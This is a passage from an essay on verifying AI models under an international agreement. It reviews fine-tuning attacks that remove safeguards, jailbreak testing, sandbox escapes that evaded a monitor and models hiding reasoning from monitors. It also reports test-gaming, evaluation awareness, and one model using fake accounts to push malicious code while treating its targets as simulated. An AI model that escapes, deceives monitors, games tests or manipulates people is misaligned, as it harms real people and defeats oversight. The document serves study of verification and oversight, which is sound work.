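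*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also varied the method of attack. It tested nine methods on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection, and searched for the most effective settings. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a similar scale. The paper also cites a review which found that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result confirmed by outside testers was several hundred. A verifier should therefore be sceptical of a developer's own durability figures.

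An owner can also weaken a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues trained protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text and found that one leading type of safeguard quickly stopped working. An inspector who saw that a model's fingerprint had changed after a routine update would not know whether the model had become more dangerous, and the owner might not either.

Further training has limits. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. Removing a refusal is evidently much easier than adding an ability the model never had.

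### The same weights with different software

The owner can change what a model does without changing its weights. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with those of American models. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers switched off the safeguards in the software around the closed American models to measure the most those models could do. The public versions run with these safeguards on. A verifier who checked only the weights could not tell the two versions apart.

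A verified model can also behave differently when it has access to documents or search tools. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, then gave it 1,000 questions along with scientific abstracts that contained the answers. The model did well despite lacking the knowledge itself. A verifier who tested it without a search tool would have underestimated what it could do with one. How much this matters depends on the task, since a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help to read it.

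Users can also get around a model's rules by how they phrase their requests. A developer can declare the fixed instructions a model starts with, but not what millions of users will later type. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way past a model's rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable.

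Russia made a similar complaint about the Mk 41 launchers in Romania, fearing that new software would let them fire a different missile. But somebody would still have had to deliver those missiles, whereas a model can behave differently without any delivery that an outsider could watch for.

### What the weights reveal

Measuring a bomb bay can show an engineer which weapons a bomber cannot carry. The B-1B's bay doors, for example, were too short for a nuclear cruise missile. Nobody knows of a similar measurement that would show what an AI model cannot do. Its abilities depend on how billions of numbers work together, and an inspector cannot identify the ones that would let it design a weapon or deceive a user.

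Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model as it runs. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the model's behaviour in automated tests. A judge then scored each test from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected those signs to a specific choice the model made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model.

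Such tools can therefore detect something that a model never writes down, which would be very useful to an inspector, but they don't list what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. Even within these tests, cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model may also have abilities that don't show in its ordinary behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If so, a model that refuses to answer may still be able to give one. Direct tests of knowledge can also mislead. On one widely used test of dangerous biology, with four options per question, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25%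 for random guessing. They had to discard many questions before the test measured knowledge reasonably well.

More thorough testing would help find accidental flaws, but it would help less against a developer who deliberately hides something. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, a developer can build a hidden behaviour into some kinds of model that no efficient test can find. An inspector worried about this would have to check how the developer trained the model, for instance by rerunning parts of the training, because examining the finished model might never be enough.

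Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and inspectors could read it, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. In May 2026, UK AISI published a report on how oversight might deteriorate, based on 25 expert interviews (introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, its researchers found that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

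凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models solved this way would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

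AISI also told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

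### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bomber, a model can behave differently when it is being inspected. In one of UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. UK AISI published the finding on 2 December alongside its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

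A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought, but a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that it can affect behaviour a great deal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated 34% of the time in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt began with an added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

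Inspectors would also struggle to interpret an improvement in test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Both organisations can run their own experiments on the models, so a treaty inspectorate with less access would probably do no better at explaining the improvement.

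Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without breaking a rule. If it behaves the same way in ordinary use, the verifier can use the formula for sampling a data centre's records to conclude with 95% confidence that the model breaks the rule less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model behaves well whenever it identifies a run as a likely test, the runs it identified that way are not evidence about ordinary use. The verifier should leave them out of the calculation, which raises the 0.3% limit.

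| Runs the verifier leaves out | Runs that still count | Highest rate of violations consistent with a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43%, the share in which Anthropic's readings tied awareness to a choice | 570 | 0.5% |
| 96%, the share in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in AISI's test | 40 | 7.2% |

The last row is a worst case, because it assumes that even a passing suspicion always changes the model's behaviour. The two percentages also come from different tests. Still, a verifier who does not know which row applies cannot safely claim the 0.3%. Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient remedy, because at 96% only 1,000 of every 25,000 runs count.

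Bad behaviour in a test is much better evidence than good behaviour, so a verifier should take a failed test seriously and be cautious about a passed one. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, invalidly, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

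IAEA inspectors dealt with a similar problem at Fordow by arriving unannounced. The equivalent for a model is a test that looks like ordinary work, which is hard to write if the model is good at spotting artificial details. Verifiers could instead sample the operator's records of what the model did in real use. But monitoring can change behaviour too. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored.

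Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. Washington and Beijing would therefore both have reason to doubt a passing result from the other's models.

### Attesting every run

Attestation before every run would stop the owner from secretly swapping in a retrained model. Developers could extend the chip's report to cover the fixed instructions, the list of permitted tools and the surrounding safeguards. The report would then also show whether someone had switched those safeguards off, as the testers did for the Kimi K3 comparison. Provided the chip's keys are secure, this is the best available protection against changes made after a check.

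Attestation would also let a verifier apply test results to the model in everyday use, because the tested model and the one in use would have the same fingerprint. It would not make the tests more reliable. A model that has a hidden behaviour, or that behaves well only under test, still has a valid fingerprint.

The rule would also have to allow for urgent repairs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If an agreement had required approval for each new fingerprint, testing might have caught the fault before release, but a repair that needed new weights would also have had to wait for approval. Allowing a return to any previously approved version would avoid that delay in cases like this one.

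### Restricting who can alter the weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret can stop outsiders from retraining the model freely. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as protecting the weights of their most advanced models. But OpenAI had published the weights of two less advanced models without tamper-resistant safeguards, and it let customers fine-tune some other models through its own service.

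Keeping a model secret protects against criminals and careless customers, but a treaty mainly has to restrain the owner. The owner can still retrain the model at any time, and secrecy makes this harder for others to notice. An agreement would need something like a lock that prevents retraining without the other side's consent, which FlexHEG devices might one day provide.

The restriction also cannot be imposed after publication. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month, and that there is no reliable way to stop the use of existing copies. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protection can only make this more laborious. Verifiers would therefore have to finish before release, and they might have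 little time. Kimi K3, for example, became available on 16 July 2026, and its developer planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering the training data. A program first searched for suspicious terms, such as names linked to pathogens. In one version, a small AI model then reviewed the flagged documents from the later stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside the filtered subject.

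The filtered models resisted attack through all 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as long as the other safeguards compared. Filtering lasted longer than any other safeguard in these studies. But the original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many, so a government with a data centre could easily train for much longer. The filtered models also did well on the missing subject when they could look up the information, and no safeguard tested withstood a combination of attacks.

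Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computer networks without also removing the ability to defend them. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective, so the results also depend on how the filtering is done.

Filtering has an advantage for verification because inspectors could repeat it. The researchers' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, less than 1% of the computing used for training. Given access to the training data in a secure facility, inspectors could run an agreed filter again and see whether anything was left. They would then have to confirm that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else, which depends on the much less mature methods for rerunning training.

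### Limiting hardware instead of behaviour

Governments could limit the chips available to train and run models instead of judging what the models do. Inspectors can count chips, and the count does not depend on how a model behaves during an inspection. But such limits restrict a medical model and a weapons model of the same size equally.

Hardware limits are best at preventing a government from training a powerful new model. The gpt-oss experiment offers some support for this, since even determined fine-tuning did not bring that model up to o3's level. Ability also mattered more than safeguards with Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack on a company's network, but it completed only 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a less capable model is not necessarily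 safe.

These limits do very little to prevent changes to an existing model. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues needed two chips, well below even the 16-chip threshold in the 2025 draft treaty. Lowering the threshold to two would cover a vast number of ordinary offices and laboratories.
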